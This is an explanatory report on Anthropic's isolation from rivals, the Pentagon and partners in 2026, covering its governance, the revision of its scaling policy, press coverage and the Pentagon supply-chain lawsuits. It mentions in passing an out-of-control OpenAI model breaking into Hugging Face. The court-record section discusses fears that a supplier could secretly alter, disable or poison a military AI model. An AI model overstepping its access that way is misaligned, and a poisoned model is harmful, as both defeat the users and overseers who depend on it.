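# Anthropic's isolation from competitors, governments and partners before its 2026 share sale

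## Anthropic, its stated principles and its plan to sell shares

Anthropic is an American artificial intelligence company that makes Claude, a family of AI models that write text and software and carry out tasks on a computer. Like OpenAI and Google DeepMind, it is a frontier lab, a company that builds the most capable AI models. Anthropic (2026) announced that investors put $65 billion into the company in May 2026, valuing it at $965 billion. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had been valued at $852 billion two months earlier, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic raises $65B in Series H funding*.

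By July Anthropic was quarreling openly with rival labs, the US government and some of its own partners. The Wall Street Journal reported a backlash against it in Silicon Valley that month, and Axios called it both the world's most valuable startup and the most isolated AI leader. Those descriptions seem at odds, because an isolated company would normally struggle to raise money, and Anthropic had raised $65 billion. Its isolation mattered to more people than usual because it was preparing an initial public offering (IPO), a company's first sale of shares to the general public, and had long presented itself as the conscience of its industry.

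### Founding and business

Former OpenAI executives founded Anthropic in 2021, frustrated that AI's potential and concerns about its safety were not getting serious enough attention. This brief account, given in AFP's *Five things to know about Anthropic ahead of Wall Street debut* (2026), matches how the company presents itself. Hagey's *The Decadelong Feud Shaping the Future of AI* (Wall Street Journal, March 2026) gives a more complicated account.

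Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, joined OpenAI in 2016. In 2017 Greg Brockman, an OpenAI co-founder, suggested selling artificial general intelligence (a hypothetical AI that could do most human intellectual work) to the nuclear powers on the UN Security Council. Amodei thought that selling it to Russia and China came close to treason, and he considered quitting. But Hagey also describes years of fighting over who could work on OpenAI's language models and who got credit for them, and Amodei's anger at learning late about a planned meeting with Barack Obama. When Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked him to stay at the end of 2020, Amodei demanded to report directly to the board and said he could not work with Brockman. In his last weeks he wrote a memo that contrasted "market companies", which try to improve the world by selling products, with "public-good companies",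 which do safety research and deal with the dangers of AI. He wrote that the ideal mix was 75% public good and 25% market. He then left with his sister Daniela, now Anthropic's president, and nearly a dozen others.

Hagey relied on interviews with current and former employees of both companies and people close to their leaders, many of whom presumably take a side in the quarrel. The article still makes it fairly clear that the hostility between Anthropic and OpenAI began years before any policy dispute of 2026 and is partly personal.

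Anthropic earns its money by selling access to Claude, mainly to businesses. Its products include Claude Code, a programming tool, and Cowork, which does office tasks. Customers can also use Claude through Amazon, Google and Microsoft's cloud services. In May 2026, Anthropic put its run-rate revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) at more than $47 billion. Some of its suppliers are also competitors. Google, for example, provides it with computing capacity and owns Google DeepMind.

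### Who controls the company

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which means its directors must balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by its conduct, and a stated public purpose, according to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the filing that describes the company and its risks to buyers of its shares. Willison (2026), a programmer, published the wording of that purpose from Anthropic's incorporation papers. In 2021 it was to develop advanced AI responsibly for the "cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity"; in later versions it became "the long term benefit of humanity".

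This status lets a board give up profit for the public's sake, but gives the public no way to make it do so. Anthropic made this point in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* to explain why it had also created the Trust. The trustees have no financial stake in the company and have backgrounds in fields such as AI safety and national security. The Trust holds a special class of stock that pays nothing but generally lets the trustees elect and remove a majority of the board. They did not have that power from the start, and *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, by Morley, Berger and Simmerman, describes it as growing over time. All three served as outside counsel to Anthropic, so their account is informed but friendly to the company.

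The share sale came with an arrangement that offsets the Trust's power. The seven co-founders own a company that holds a single share of another special class, which carries 50.1% of the votes on general stockholder matters, including the election of the directors whom the Trust does not choose. Employees get a class of stock with voting rights only on certain limited matters. Mowshowitz (2026), a writer who follows the AI industry, read the filing closely in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* and concluded that founders and employees acting together can overrule the Trust, and that the founders will largely run the company until enough of them leave.

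Members of the public who buy shares cannot outvote the founders. The law allows Anthropic's leaders to keep a policy that annoys customers or governments, and outside shareholders can do little about it, but nothing in the company's structure requires the leaders to keep such a policy. The headline of ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) described the filing as leaving the company "wiggle room". Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) had suggested in June that the public purpose might lead some investors to discount the stock.

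### Principles in the company's own documents

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, set out the precautions the company would take before releasing a model. The original version defined thresholds of ability, such as being able to help someone make a biological weapon, and assigned each one a set of safeguards called an AI Safety Level. If a model was about to reach a threshold and the safeguards were not ready, Anthropic would pause, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* by the research institute GovAI. The 2025 *Responsible Scaling Policy* still called this a "public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate protections. In May 2025, under these rules, Anthropic switched on its third level of safeguards for the relevant models, including programs that screen users' messages and the model's answers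 for material on chemical and biological weapons.

Anthropic also held that Claude should stay off limits to the military for mass surveillance of Americans and for weapons that select and fire on targets with no human involved. The Pentagon wanted its suppliers to permit any lawful use. Hagey reported that by late March 2026 the Pentagon had barred Anthropic from its business and Anthropic was suing.

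Anthropic has asked for regulation that would bind it as well as other developers. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) says that outside bodies should probably decide which frontier developers must make a case for the safety of their systems, and whether that case is good enough, while sparing smaller developers needless burdens. In a post on the policy's revision, Anthropic (2026) cited with approval laws in California and New York and the European Union's code of practice for AI, which require frontier developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks.

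### The revision of February 2026

On February 24, 2026, Anthropic rewrote its scaling policy and dropped the central promise, which was to hold back a model if it could not guarantee that the risks were under control. Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer, explained to TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

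The policy contains a longer version of the same argument. Anthropic wrote that the danger to the world depends on what all developers do together. If one careful company stops while the others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful company loses its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic called this a collective action problem and conceded that the situation "has not yet arisen". In its post, it added practical difficulties. Tests of dangerous abilities had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could not confidently claim that the risk was low, but the results did not prove that it was high. Politics in Washington had turned toward competitiveness and growth. Some of the strongest safeguards might be impossible for one company to build. Researchers at RAND, a policy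 institute, had described their top standard for protecting a model from theft as "currently not possible".

Anthropic replaced the promise with disclosures and some conditional commitments. It now publishes a risk report every three to six months, which outsiders review in certain circumstances. It also publishes a roadmap of safety goals and grades itself on them, but says they are not "hard commitments". It will still delay a highly capable model in two situations. The first is when it cannot yet argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match the model. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor at that level can make such an argument, and its own protections fall short of theirs.

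A close race that includes even one careless developer meets neither condition, so Anthropic would not be committed to delaying. A promise to stop would also have hurt the company most in that situation. Its reasoning is respectable, since a pause by one lab may well achieve little. But the old promise was valuable to outsiders because it did not depend on what competitors did or on Anthropic's own estimate of its lead.

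CNN's *Anthropic ditches its core safety promise* (2026) reported the change alongside the Pentagon dispute, which was coming to a head that same week. Anthropic was holding out against a very large customer over how that customer could use Claude, while giving up a safety commitment because it did not want to be the only company bound by it. Its willingness to stand alone therefore varied from one principle to another. The change log in a later edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four further versions by July 8.

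### Closed models, open-weight models and distillation

Several of the disputes of 2026 were about who may hold a copy of a powerful model. Claude is a closed model, which means users can reach it only through its maker's service. When someone asks Claude to check a contract, the text goes to computers run by Anthropic or a cloud partner, which send back an answer. The user doesn't receive a copy of the model.

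Anyone can download, run and modify an open-weight model's weights, the billions of numbers learned in training that determine how it responds. A hospital could install one of Meta's Llama models on its own servers and adapt it to its own records without sending patient details outside the building. The maker cannot recall a copy once it is released, which makes these models both appealing and worrying. Public letters about open-weight models added to Anthropic's disputes in July 2026.

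Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. A startup might give a strong model a hundred thousand math problems, collect the worked answers and train a smaller, cheaper model to imitate them. Because this requires no access to the strong model's weights, competitors can distill even a closed model. Its maker therefore has a commercial reason to forbid distillation, in addition to a safety one.

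### Four meanings of isolation

People who call Anthropic isolated may have any of four things in mind:

- Standing alone on a policy: Anthropic takes a position that no other frontier lab shares.
- Being shut out of contracts: a buyer, such as a government department, refuses to deal with it.
- Losing partners' trust: companies that build on Claude, or sell it, come to expect that Anthropic will act against their interests.
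- Losing business: customers leave or spend less.

One kind of isolation can lead to another. Anthropic lost the Pentagon's business because of its stand on military uses. But one kind can also occur without another, or even make another less likely. A position that no competitor shares may attract customers. Hagey reported that people inside Anthropic describe its brand as the "healthy alternative" to its rivals, a pitch that works only if the rivals look different. Exclusion by one buyer, even a huge one, need not reduce total sales. Investors valued Anthropic at $380 billion in February 2026, before the Pentagon's ban, and at $965 billion in May, after it.

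Trust is harder to judge from the outside. A software company that has stopped trusting Anthropic may keep paying for Claude until it finds an equally good substitute, and its distrust won't show up in sales figures before then. A well-liked AI company can also lose customers to a cheaper model. A rising valuation is therefore decent evidence that investors expect the business to grow, but poor evidence about whether partners trust Anthropic or other labs agree with it.

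### The share sale and the events of 2026

Anthropic submitted a confidential draft of its prospectus to the US Securities and Exchange Commission on June 1 (Anthropic, 2026). The public version followed on October 26, a few weeks after Dario Amodei argued in an essay for slowing the development of the most advanced models (PBS News, *Anthropic files for potentially the biggest IPO ever*, 2026). On November 18 Anthropic priced 980 million shares at $83 each (Anthropic, 2026). The price was above the expected range and valued the company at $1.5 trillion (AP, *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share*, 2026). The $81.3 billion total was a record, ahead of the $75 billion SpaceX raised in June (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). The shares closed their first day of trading at just over $97, 17% above the offer price (Stan, *Anthropic shares close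 17% above IPO price*, 2026).

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| January 9 | Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth orders that Pentagon AI contracts permit any lawful use. |
| February | Anthropic raises $30 billion at a valuation of $380 billion. |
| February | Anthropic runs Super Bowl advertisements aimed at OpenAI's decision to put ads in its chatbot. |
| February 24 | Anthropic publishes version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. |
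| March | OpenAI raises $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion. |
| By March 27 | Anthropic is suing the Trump administration over its exclusion from Pentagon business. |
| May 28 | Anthropic announces $65 billion of new investment at a valuation of $965 billion. |
| June 1 | Anthropic submits a confidential draft prospectus. |
| June | A US export order affects Anthropic. |
| July 8 | Anthropic issues version 3.4 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. |
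| July | Public letters on open-weight models appear. |
| July | The Wall Street Journal reports a Silicon Valley backlash, and Axios calls Anthropic the most isolated AI leader. |
| October 26 | Anthropic files its prospectus publicly. |
| November 18 | Anthropic prices its shares at $83. |
| November 19 | Trading in the shares begins on the Nasdaq exchange under the symbol ANT. |
| Mid-December | The underwriters' 30-day option to buy up to 147 million more shares ends. |

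## What the Wall Street Journal and Axios reported

Most of the talk about Anthropic's isolation in the summer of 2026 goes back to three articles published within two weeks of each other. The Wall Street Journal reported on distrust among startup founders, software executives and researchers. Axios listed policy disputes in which Anthropic stood apart from its rivals or from the government. The Information, a technology business publication, profiled Dario Amodei and described how he had annoyed other chief executives and some of his own investors. The three articles concern different people and rest on different kinds of evidence.

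### The Journal on founders and researchers

The Indian newspaper Hindustan Times also ran the Journal's article, as *A Backlash Against Anthropic Is Brewing in Silicon Valley* (2026), with a subheading about "growing distrust from startup founders and researchers". The reprint is dated July 29. A Chinese summary, *抢伙伴业务、倡导封闭AI生态，硅谷掀起反Anthropic风潮* (2026), from the news site 凤凰网 (Phoenix), was online by the evening of July 28 in New York, so the Journal had published its article by then.

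According to that summary, founders, executives and researchers told the Journal that they had started moving to cheaper AI models after Anthropic released tools that competed with other companies' products. Their main example was Claude Design, which some saw as aimed at Figma, a design software company and Anthropic partner. Some founders concluded that Anthropic might try to take their customers next. They said they then seriously considered open-weight models, especially ones from outside the American frontier labs. The release of Fable 5 in June increased the distrust, because Anthropic had limited some of its answers without telling users and kept customers' data for 30 days. Other critics doubted Anthropic's warnings about open-weight models, and some government officials thought Anthropic issued them partly to hold back competitors.

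The summary has five named critics and one named defender from outside the company.

| Person | Role | Position | Apparent interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dylan Field | Chief executive of Figma | Anthropic was not always candid | Sells software that Claude Design may compete with |
| Sarah Sachs | Head of AI at Notion, a note-taking platform | Some companies may have trusted Anthropic too much | Works for a software company that AI labs could also compete with |
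| Mark Suman | Co-founder and chief executive of Maple, an AI productivity startup | Anthropic objects to distillation after training on the whole internet without paying royalties | Sells AI tools |
| Vishal Misra | Vice dean of computing and AI at Columbia's engineering school | Anthropic makes good products but frightens the public to get regulation that suits it | None mentioned |
| Mahesh Lambe | AI researcher at a protest in San Francisco | Frontier labs are hoarding intelligence | Took part in a protest for open-weight models |
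| Kevin Bryan | Associate professor at the University of Toronto who studies innovation | Worries about open-weight models are real and widely shared | None mentioned |

Three of the critics are company executives and two are researchers. The defender, Bryan, is an academic. He argued that people will immediately break the safety limits of any openly released model, and that nobody can undo the release afterward. He was defending Anthropic's view of the risk, and the summary includes no outsider who defends its treatment of software partners.

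Some of the anger that the Journal found was directed at large AI labs in general. Lambe's complaint applies to OpenAI as much as to Anthropic, as does the worry in the article that the two companies will dominate the market. The chief executive of Hugging Face, which provides open-source AI tools, helped organize the protest that Lambe attended, and an out-of-control OpenAI model had recently broken into Hugging Face.

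Field's criticism was also three months old. Upstarts Media, a publication about startups, had reported it in April, relying on people who were in the room. Three days after Anthropic announced Claude Design, Andrew Reed, a member of Figma's board, asked Field at a private industry event about his relationship with Anthropic. "They were not consistently candid in their communications," Field answered. OpenAI's board had used almost the same words in 2023 to explain firing Sam Altman, so Field probably chose them carefully. Sachs was at the event too. Their remarks are good evidence that Claude Design immediately angered people in the industry, but they don't show that relations were getting worse in July.

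Anthropic answered most of the complaints. A spokesperson told the Journal that the limits were necessary for safety and to stop foreign adversaries from using its models dangerously. Anthropic had already apologized for hiding the limits in Fable 5 and made them visible, though it still refused requests it flagged as risky. The spokesperson also said that employees could not read the stored conversations, that Anthropic had promised not to train new models on them, and that the data rule covered only Fable and Mythos. The summary includes no reply from Anthropic to the charge that it had misled Figma.

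Interviews like these are a sound way to learn that people resent a company and what reasons they give. Field, Sachs and Suman criticized the company on the record, a mild risk in an industry that depends on a few AI suppliers. But reporters looking into a backlash naturally seek out people with grievances, and a handful of interviews can't show how common those grievances are among Anthropic's customers.

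The claim that matters most for Anthropic's business, that companies were switching to other models, comes mainly from founders whom the summary does not name. The summary gives no figures for how many companies left or how much they had been spending. Price could also explain the switching, since open-weight models cost far less and Chinese developers had recently brought some of them close to the best American systems. Usage and spending records would be better evidence of who left than interviews.

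Some retellings added less reliable material. 卜's *不作死就不会死”，硅谷开始反Anthropic，Claude产品被强令封杀*, written for a Chinese financial news site, summarized the Journal's article together with an unverified Reddit claim that the US government had ordered some companies to stop using all Anthropic products by August 31. The headline included the supposed ban, so a reader could easily think the Journal had reported it.

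### Axios on policy disputes

In Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island*, published the same week, the main subject was policy. Axios wrote that Anthropic was "growing isolated across nearly every major policy fight" and gave four examples:

- Open-weight models: Anthropic was the only frontier lab that declined to sign a letter, led by Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang, urging Washington not to restrict them.
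- Military use: the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic in February over its limits on what the military could do with Claude.
- Guardrails: Anthropic had pushed for regulation harder than any other lab and proposed a regulator modeled on the Federal Aviation Administration. It then disputed the seriousness of a security flaw that the White House had raised, and the resulting export controls took Fable and Mythos offline for nearly three weeks.
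- Distillation: Anthropic accused Chinese labs of copying Claude on an industrial scale. Critics replied that distillation is a normal part of AI development, and that Anthropic had itself paid $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over pirated books.

The examples don't support "nearly every," because only the letter clearly shows Anthropic alone among the frontier labs. On regulation, Axios described a difference of degree, since other labs may want some of the same rules but campaign for them less. On distillation, it cited unnamed critics but no rival lab that disagreed with Anthropic. The Pentagon's decision shut the company out of contracts, which is serious but different from holding an unpopular opinion. The export controls came out of a quarrel with the White House, and Axios didn't report what OpenAI or Google thought of it.

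Even the letter shows less disagreement than it seems to. Google and OpenAI signed it over the weekend after its release, although both sell mostly closed models, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all went on making money in much the same way. In its article on Anthropic's isolation, Axios said the company was isolated partly because it was more willing than OpenAI to be openly confrontational, even where the two companies' views and businesses are not very far apart.

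Axios drew mostly on public material, such as the letter, a blog post by Amodei and a petition. Anyone can check who signed a letter, so this material is easier to verify than the Journal's anonymous interviews. The only hostile speaker Axios named was Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, who said that "there is no AI company more hostile to the warfighter". Michael's department was in open conflict with Anthropic, so his remark shows how angry the Pentagon was but is little evidence of how other people in government saw the company. Axios also wrote that Anthropic had strained its relations with developers and partners, but it quoted nobody from either group.

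When Axios asked for comment, Anthropic pointed to Amodei's July 27 blog post. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had never called for a ban on open-weight models, and he described less capable ones as "a public good". He also wrote that stopping American companies from using Chinese open models would do little to hinder hostile governments. But he wanted tighter controls on dangerous models and on the sale of advanced chips to authoritarian states, and he did not sign the letter.

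The Axios article did the most to attach the word "isolated" to Anthropic, but it also judged the company to be in "an extraordinarily strong position", perhaps the strongest of any AI lab. Anthropic's models ranked at the top of most independent benchmarks, and business customers kept paying high prices despite complaints about cost and restrictions. Anthropic had also just joined more than 1,100 employees of rival labs in asking the US government to help develop tools for pacing frontier AI. Axios took this as a sign that more of the industry was coming to share Anthropic's main worry.

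Axios ended by suggesting that Anthropic's caution and refusal to compromise had isolated it but also helped build its lead. This is possible, but the article gives no evidence for it. Customers may simply have wanted the best model and ignored its maker's politics.

The Next Web's *Anthropic is alone in every AI policy fight. It's winning anyway* repeats the same examples and conclusion, and credits Axios. It adds hardly any reporting, so it should not count as a second source for the claim. Its headline also omits "nearly".

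### The Information on rival executives and investors

In early August, The Information published "How Dario Amodei Spread Anthropic's Religion and Stirred Up Silicon Valley", by Cory Weinberg, Stephanie Palazzolo and Amir Efrati. It opens with a meeting between Anthropic and its investors and advisers earlier in the year, when the company was thriving but the public had a very poor opinion of AI. One director suggested a charm offensive about AI's promise in areas such as drug discovery, like those Microsoft and Facebook ran in their boom years. Amodei declined. "The stakes here are more existential," he said, according to a person present. During the World Cup, Anthropic instead ran a television commercial that began with dark images, including a row of tombstones.

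According to the Chinese translation in 凤凰网's *Anthropic创始人的“抽象”B面* (2026), the profile also reports that the heads of Palantir, Microsoft, Nvidia and Meta had all recently criticized Amodei, directly or indirectly. The complaints were that he had gathered too much power, was too gloomy about the risks of AI, and exaggerated the dangers of open-source models. The profile does not match each complaint to an executive.

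All four companies had signed the open-weights letter, and each had other reasons to object to Amodei. Nvidia sells the kind of advanced chips whose export he wants to restrict. Meta has released open-weight models. Palantir supplies software to the Pentagon, which was in a dispute with Anthropic. Microsoft's position is more awkward because it offers Claude to its cloud customers and so stands to gain from Anthropic's success. Their criticism may still be right, but these interests make it weaker evidence than criticism from disinterested companies would be.

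Anthropic's investors had less obvious reasons to criticize the company, since many stood to make a lot of money from it, but some complained in private that Amodei's campaign for stricter regulation was hurting Anthropic and the whole industry. Several said they had almost no influence over him. Others were frustrated that he seemed not to listen even to experienced technology executives about serious threats to the company, such as the conflict with the Pentagon and the Commerce Department's restrictions on its models. One investor thought he was more like a religious leader than a chief executive. Before investing, another had written down the risk that Amodei didn't really care about making money. A fund manager who had met with Anthropic before the share sale wanted Amodei to stop scaring everyone.

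These investors are anonymous, and the profile does not indicate what share of Anthropic's backers they represent. None of them is on record as selling because of Amodei's views. Still, their complaints are evidence that competitors and political opponents were not the only people who found him difficult. The record share sale in November suggests that fund managers were willing to invest despite their doubts.

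Eric Ries, an entrepreneur and investor who has advised Amodei on corporate governance, spoke on the record. He expected tension with shareholders to make Amodei's life as head of a public company extremely difficult. Ries argued that Anthropic has to keep investors happy because it needs to raise more money for expensive chips and data centers, and he wondered what would happen once the share price fell. The founders' control of the votes doesn't remove this pressure, because shareholders can still decline to buy more stock.

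The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and David Sacks, who are close to the Trump administration, accused Amodei of regulatory capture. So did Bill Gurley, a venture capitalist with no stake in Anthropic.

Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman from Oklahoma, defended Amodei and attributed most of the criticism to envy of Anthropic's success. He described a November 2025 meeting where the two first discussed a donation from Anthropic to Public First Action, the political nonprofit Carson runs. Carson suggested giving anonymously, as most donors to such groups do, and warned that the process would get messy, but Amodei insisted on using Anthropic's name. Carson concluded that Amodei is highly principled, though he acknowledged that people may reasonably dispute whether the principles are right. Because Anthropic funds his organization, Carson's praise deserves about as much caution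 as the criticism from Nvidia or Meta. His account of the donation is more useful because it describes a specific choice that exposed Anthropic to attack.

The profile also suggests that Amodei's habits are older than Anthropic. Seven people who had worked with him at OpenAI described his efforts to gain more control over the technology they were building. His teams kept much of their code and many of their internal discussions private, though people at OpenAI usually shared both. In 2018 he proposed that businesses and governments wanting access to artificial general intelligence should have to respect democratic and human rights norms. Other managers rejected this because they thought OpenAI could not judge who met the standard. The disagreement clearly resembles his later quarrel with the Pentagon, though some of these former colleagues may have opposed him in the disputes at OpenAI.

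People close to Anthropic could name hardly anyone who influences Amodei apart from his sister Daniela, the other co-founders and his wife, Camilla Clark. The reporters described a bunker mentality inside the company and strong loyalty among employees. A chief executive who takes advice from very few people is isolated in another way, even if the company has plenty of allies and customers.

Amodei addressed the complaints about his tone in a post later that month. Fortune (2026) reported that he called the industry's problem a crisis of trust and doubted that "a glitzy marketing campaign with a positive spin" would solve it. He was in effect publicly repeating his answer to the director who had proposed a charm offensive. He also wrote that the fairest criticism of AI companies, including Anthropic, was that "we haven't yet delivered on our big promises to benefit the world".

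### Coverage after the summer

Anthropic's relations shifted again within weeks. *AI's man of the moment* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Amodei, who had been the target of a smear campaign by President Trump's supporters, had gone to a private White House dinner with Trump by late September. One dinner doesn't settle the company's dispute with the government, but it does show that Anthropic was hardly cut off from it.

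*Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) described an acrimonious split between the newly public company and the AI safety movement that had helped create it. In July, Anthropic's loudest critics had thought it was too worried about AI or suspected it of faking the worry. By the end of November, the company was also losing early allies who had shared its fear that AI could end humanity.

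## Court records on the Pentagon's exclusion of Claude

The Pentagon's break with Anthropic is better documented than the company's other disputes because Anthropic filed two lawsuits on March 9, 2026, which put emails, internal memos and sworn declarations on the public record. These records mostly concern one kind of isolation, exclusion from contracts. Two courts reviewed much the same events and disagreed about why the Pentagon had acted.

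### The contract dispute

The Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, used to trust Anthropic. US intelligence and defense agencies had used Claude since 2024. The Pentagon gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California recounted this history in *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), her final ruling in one of the two cases. Most of the facts in it were undisputed.

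National security users had their own versions of Claude, called Claude Gov, with looser rules than the commercial product. They could use these versions to analyze foreign intelligence and conduct offensive cyber operations. But the terms always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, Anthropic's two red lines. These limits existed only in the contract, and Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude or enforce them by technical means.

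In fall 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon began discussing Claude's use on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction and let the military and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on autonomous weapons and surveillance. From December 4 to March 4, Dario Amodei exchanged emails and draft contract language with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. Amodei argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons, an objection that better models might one day resolve. He also argued that AI allowed kinds of surveillance that existing law did not anticipate. That objection was harder to settle, because a promise to obey the law offers little protection if the law is out of date. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another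 supplier.

On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language in every Pentagon contract for AI services. He met Amodei on February 24. Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, later described the meeting in a declaration that the government did not dispute. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that the Pentagon had many other vendors who had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5:00 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk. Alternatively, he might treat Claude as essential to national security and invoke the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply it.

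Amodei publicly refused on February 26, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" provide that access. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, President Trump posted an order for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology at once, though he gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth posted that he was directing the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk and that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours. In a memo to employees, Amodei called the protections in that deal "safety theater".

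Michael wrote a four-page risk memo dated March 2, Hegseth signed the determination on March 3, and Anthropic received notice on March 4. According to Lin, the Pentagon's chief information officer told Pentagon components on March 5 to remove Anthropic's products from all systems and networks within 180 days. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) dates that instruction to March 6. Both dates put the deadline at the start of September.

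### Two statutes and two courts

There were two cases because Hegseth designated Anthropic under two different laws. One was the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (41 U.S.C. § 4713). *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination* (Hickey, 2026) explained that a company excluded under that act has 60 days to petition the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. No other court may review the exclusion. Anthropic challenged the other designation, under 10 U.S.C. § 3252, in the federal trial court in San Francisco, along with Trump's and Hegseth's posts.

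Lin's order and the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) set out the requirements of the two laws.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Congress passed it in 2010 to protect military systems | Congress passed it in 2018 to protect federal agencies' technology |
| Who poses the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Commit sabotage, add harmful functions or otherwise "subvert" a system | Commit sabotage, add harmful functions, extract data or otherwise "manipulate" a product |
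| What the exclusion reaches | National security systems and certain technology bought for them | The agency's contracts, and subcontracts that use the supplier for the agency's work |
| Required finding | Exclusion is necessary, and no less intrusive measure is reasonably available | The same |
| Other safeguards | Consult officials, get a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, and explain the decision to Congress | Notify the supplier and let it respond first, unless an urgent security interest justifies a delay |
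| Court that heard Anthropic's challenge | Federal district court in San Francisco | D.C. Circuit |

The wording of § 4713 is broader. It refers to a "person" rather than an "adversary", and an American company with a policy disagreement is certainly a person, though a judge could decide that it is not an adversary. The section also uses "manipulate", a milder word than "subvert". Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) nevertheless argued that Congress had meant § 4713 to stop deliberate sabotage by hostile actors.

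They also conceded that the Pentagon may choose its own contractors and negotiate its own terms, and nobody was asking a judge to make the military buy Claude. Notice & Comment, an administrative law blog, pointed out that the Pentagon could have ended the relationship through ordinary procurement. Instead, it turned to a rarely used security statute. Anthropic was the first American company to receive the supply-chain label, according to *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, an article in the California Law Review.

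### The Pentagon's case

Michael's memo contains the fullest statement of the government's reasons, and Lin quoted it at length. Michael wrote that AI models are easy to manipulate and that their makers know things about them that customers do not. He said Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behavior during a military operation if it believed someone had crossed its red lines. He also said the model might drift as Anthropic introduced new data. The Pentagon, he wrote, would be operating "a black box controlled by a hostile party".

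He then explained why he considered Anthropic hostile. He said the talks had started as a manageable business negotiation, but Anthropic insisted on terms stricter than the law and wanted a role in approving operational decisions. He also said it used the negotiations for publicity, attacked the Pentagon in the press, and had leaders who, during active military operations, questioned a use of Claude that the company's existing contract clearly permitted.

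Michael later explained the "approval role" in a sworn declaration. He said that at a meeting on December 4, Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon it would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of the red lines. His alarm was understandable, since an officer under attack may not have time to call a supplier. But Anthropic was offering to relax a prohibition in special cases, not asking to approve military operations in general, and Lin found no evidence that it had sought any control beyond its two usage limits.

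The principle behind the Pentagon's position applies even if no one sabotages anything. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank, filed the only friend-of-the-court brief on the government's side in the D.C. Circuit. In a statement from the institute, senior fellow Joel Thayer said a company is free to criticize the government and turn down its business, but should not expect to become embedded in military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations". Voters can remove the officials who direct a war, but not Anthropic's executives. This is a good reason for the Pentagon to insist on its clause and to buy from someone else if a supplier refuses, but a weaker reason to label the supplier a security threat.

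Government lawyers also made narrower arguments. In March they told the D.C. Circuit that the designation was limited in scope and that Anthropic's request to halt it was premature (Lyskawa, 2026, *DOD Calls Anthropic's Supply Chain Risk Case Premature*). In May they argued that Hegseth had acted well within his discretion and had not retaliated (Setty, 2026, *Pentagon Defends Anthropic Security Risk Label At DC Circ*). They told Lin that the Pentagon would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused the clause without any public statement. They also said ordinary procurement powers would not stop Claude from entering military systems through a subcontractor.

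The Pentagon's description of the danger changed during the litigation. On March 17, Michael declared it "reasonably likely" that Anthropic would alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. According to a declaration by Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector, the company gives the military a finished model, which the Pentagon and outside cloud companies test before use. After that, the model does not change, and Anthropic cannot see the prompts, alter the model or turn it off. To update it, Anthropic has to train a whole new model, which goes through the same tests.

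In the next declaration, on March 24, Michael no longer claimed that Anthropic could interfere remotely and focused on updates instead. By the summer, the government's lawyers described the threat as "model poisoning", meaning that Anthropic might secretly corrupt a future version before delivering it. Testing could conceivably miss a well-hidden flaw, but that risk applies to every company that supplies AI models, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier in this respect than other black-box models. The Pentagon's distrust of Anthropic was the only remaining difference.

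### Judge Lin's rulings

On March 26 Lin temporarily blocked the § 3252 designation and the orders in the two posts. In *Judge Blocks Pentagon Order Branding Anthropic a National Security Risk*, Duncan quoted her rejection of the "Orwellian notion" that disagreeing with the government could make an American company a potential saboteur. Lin (2026) wrote that the injunction "restores the status quo", and it left the Pentagon free to switch to other AI providers by lawful means.

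The judge issued her final ruling on August 27, siding with Anthropic on nearly every claim. She decided the case without a trial because she found no real dispute about the important facts.

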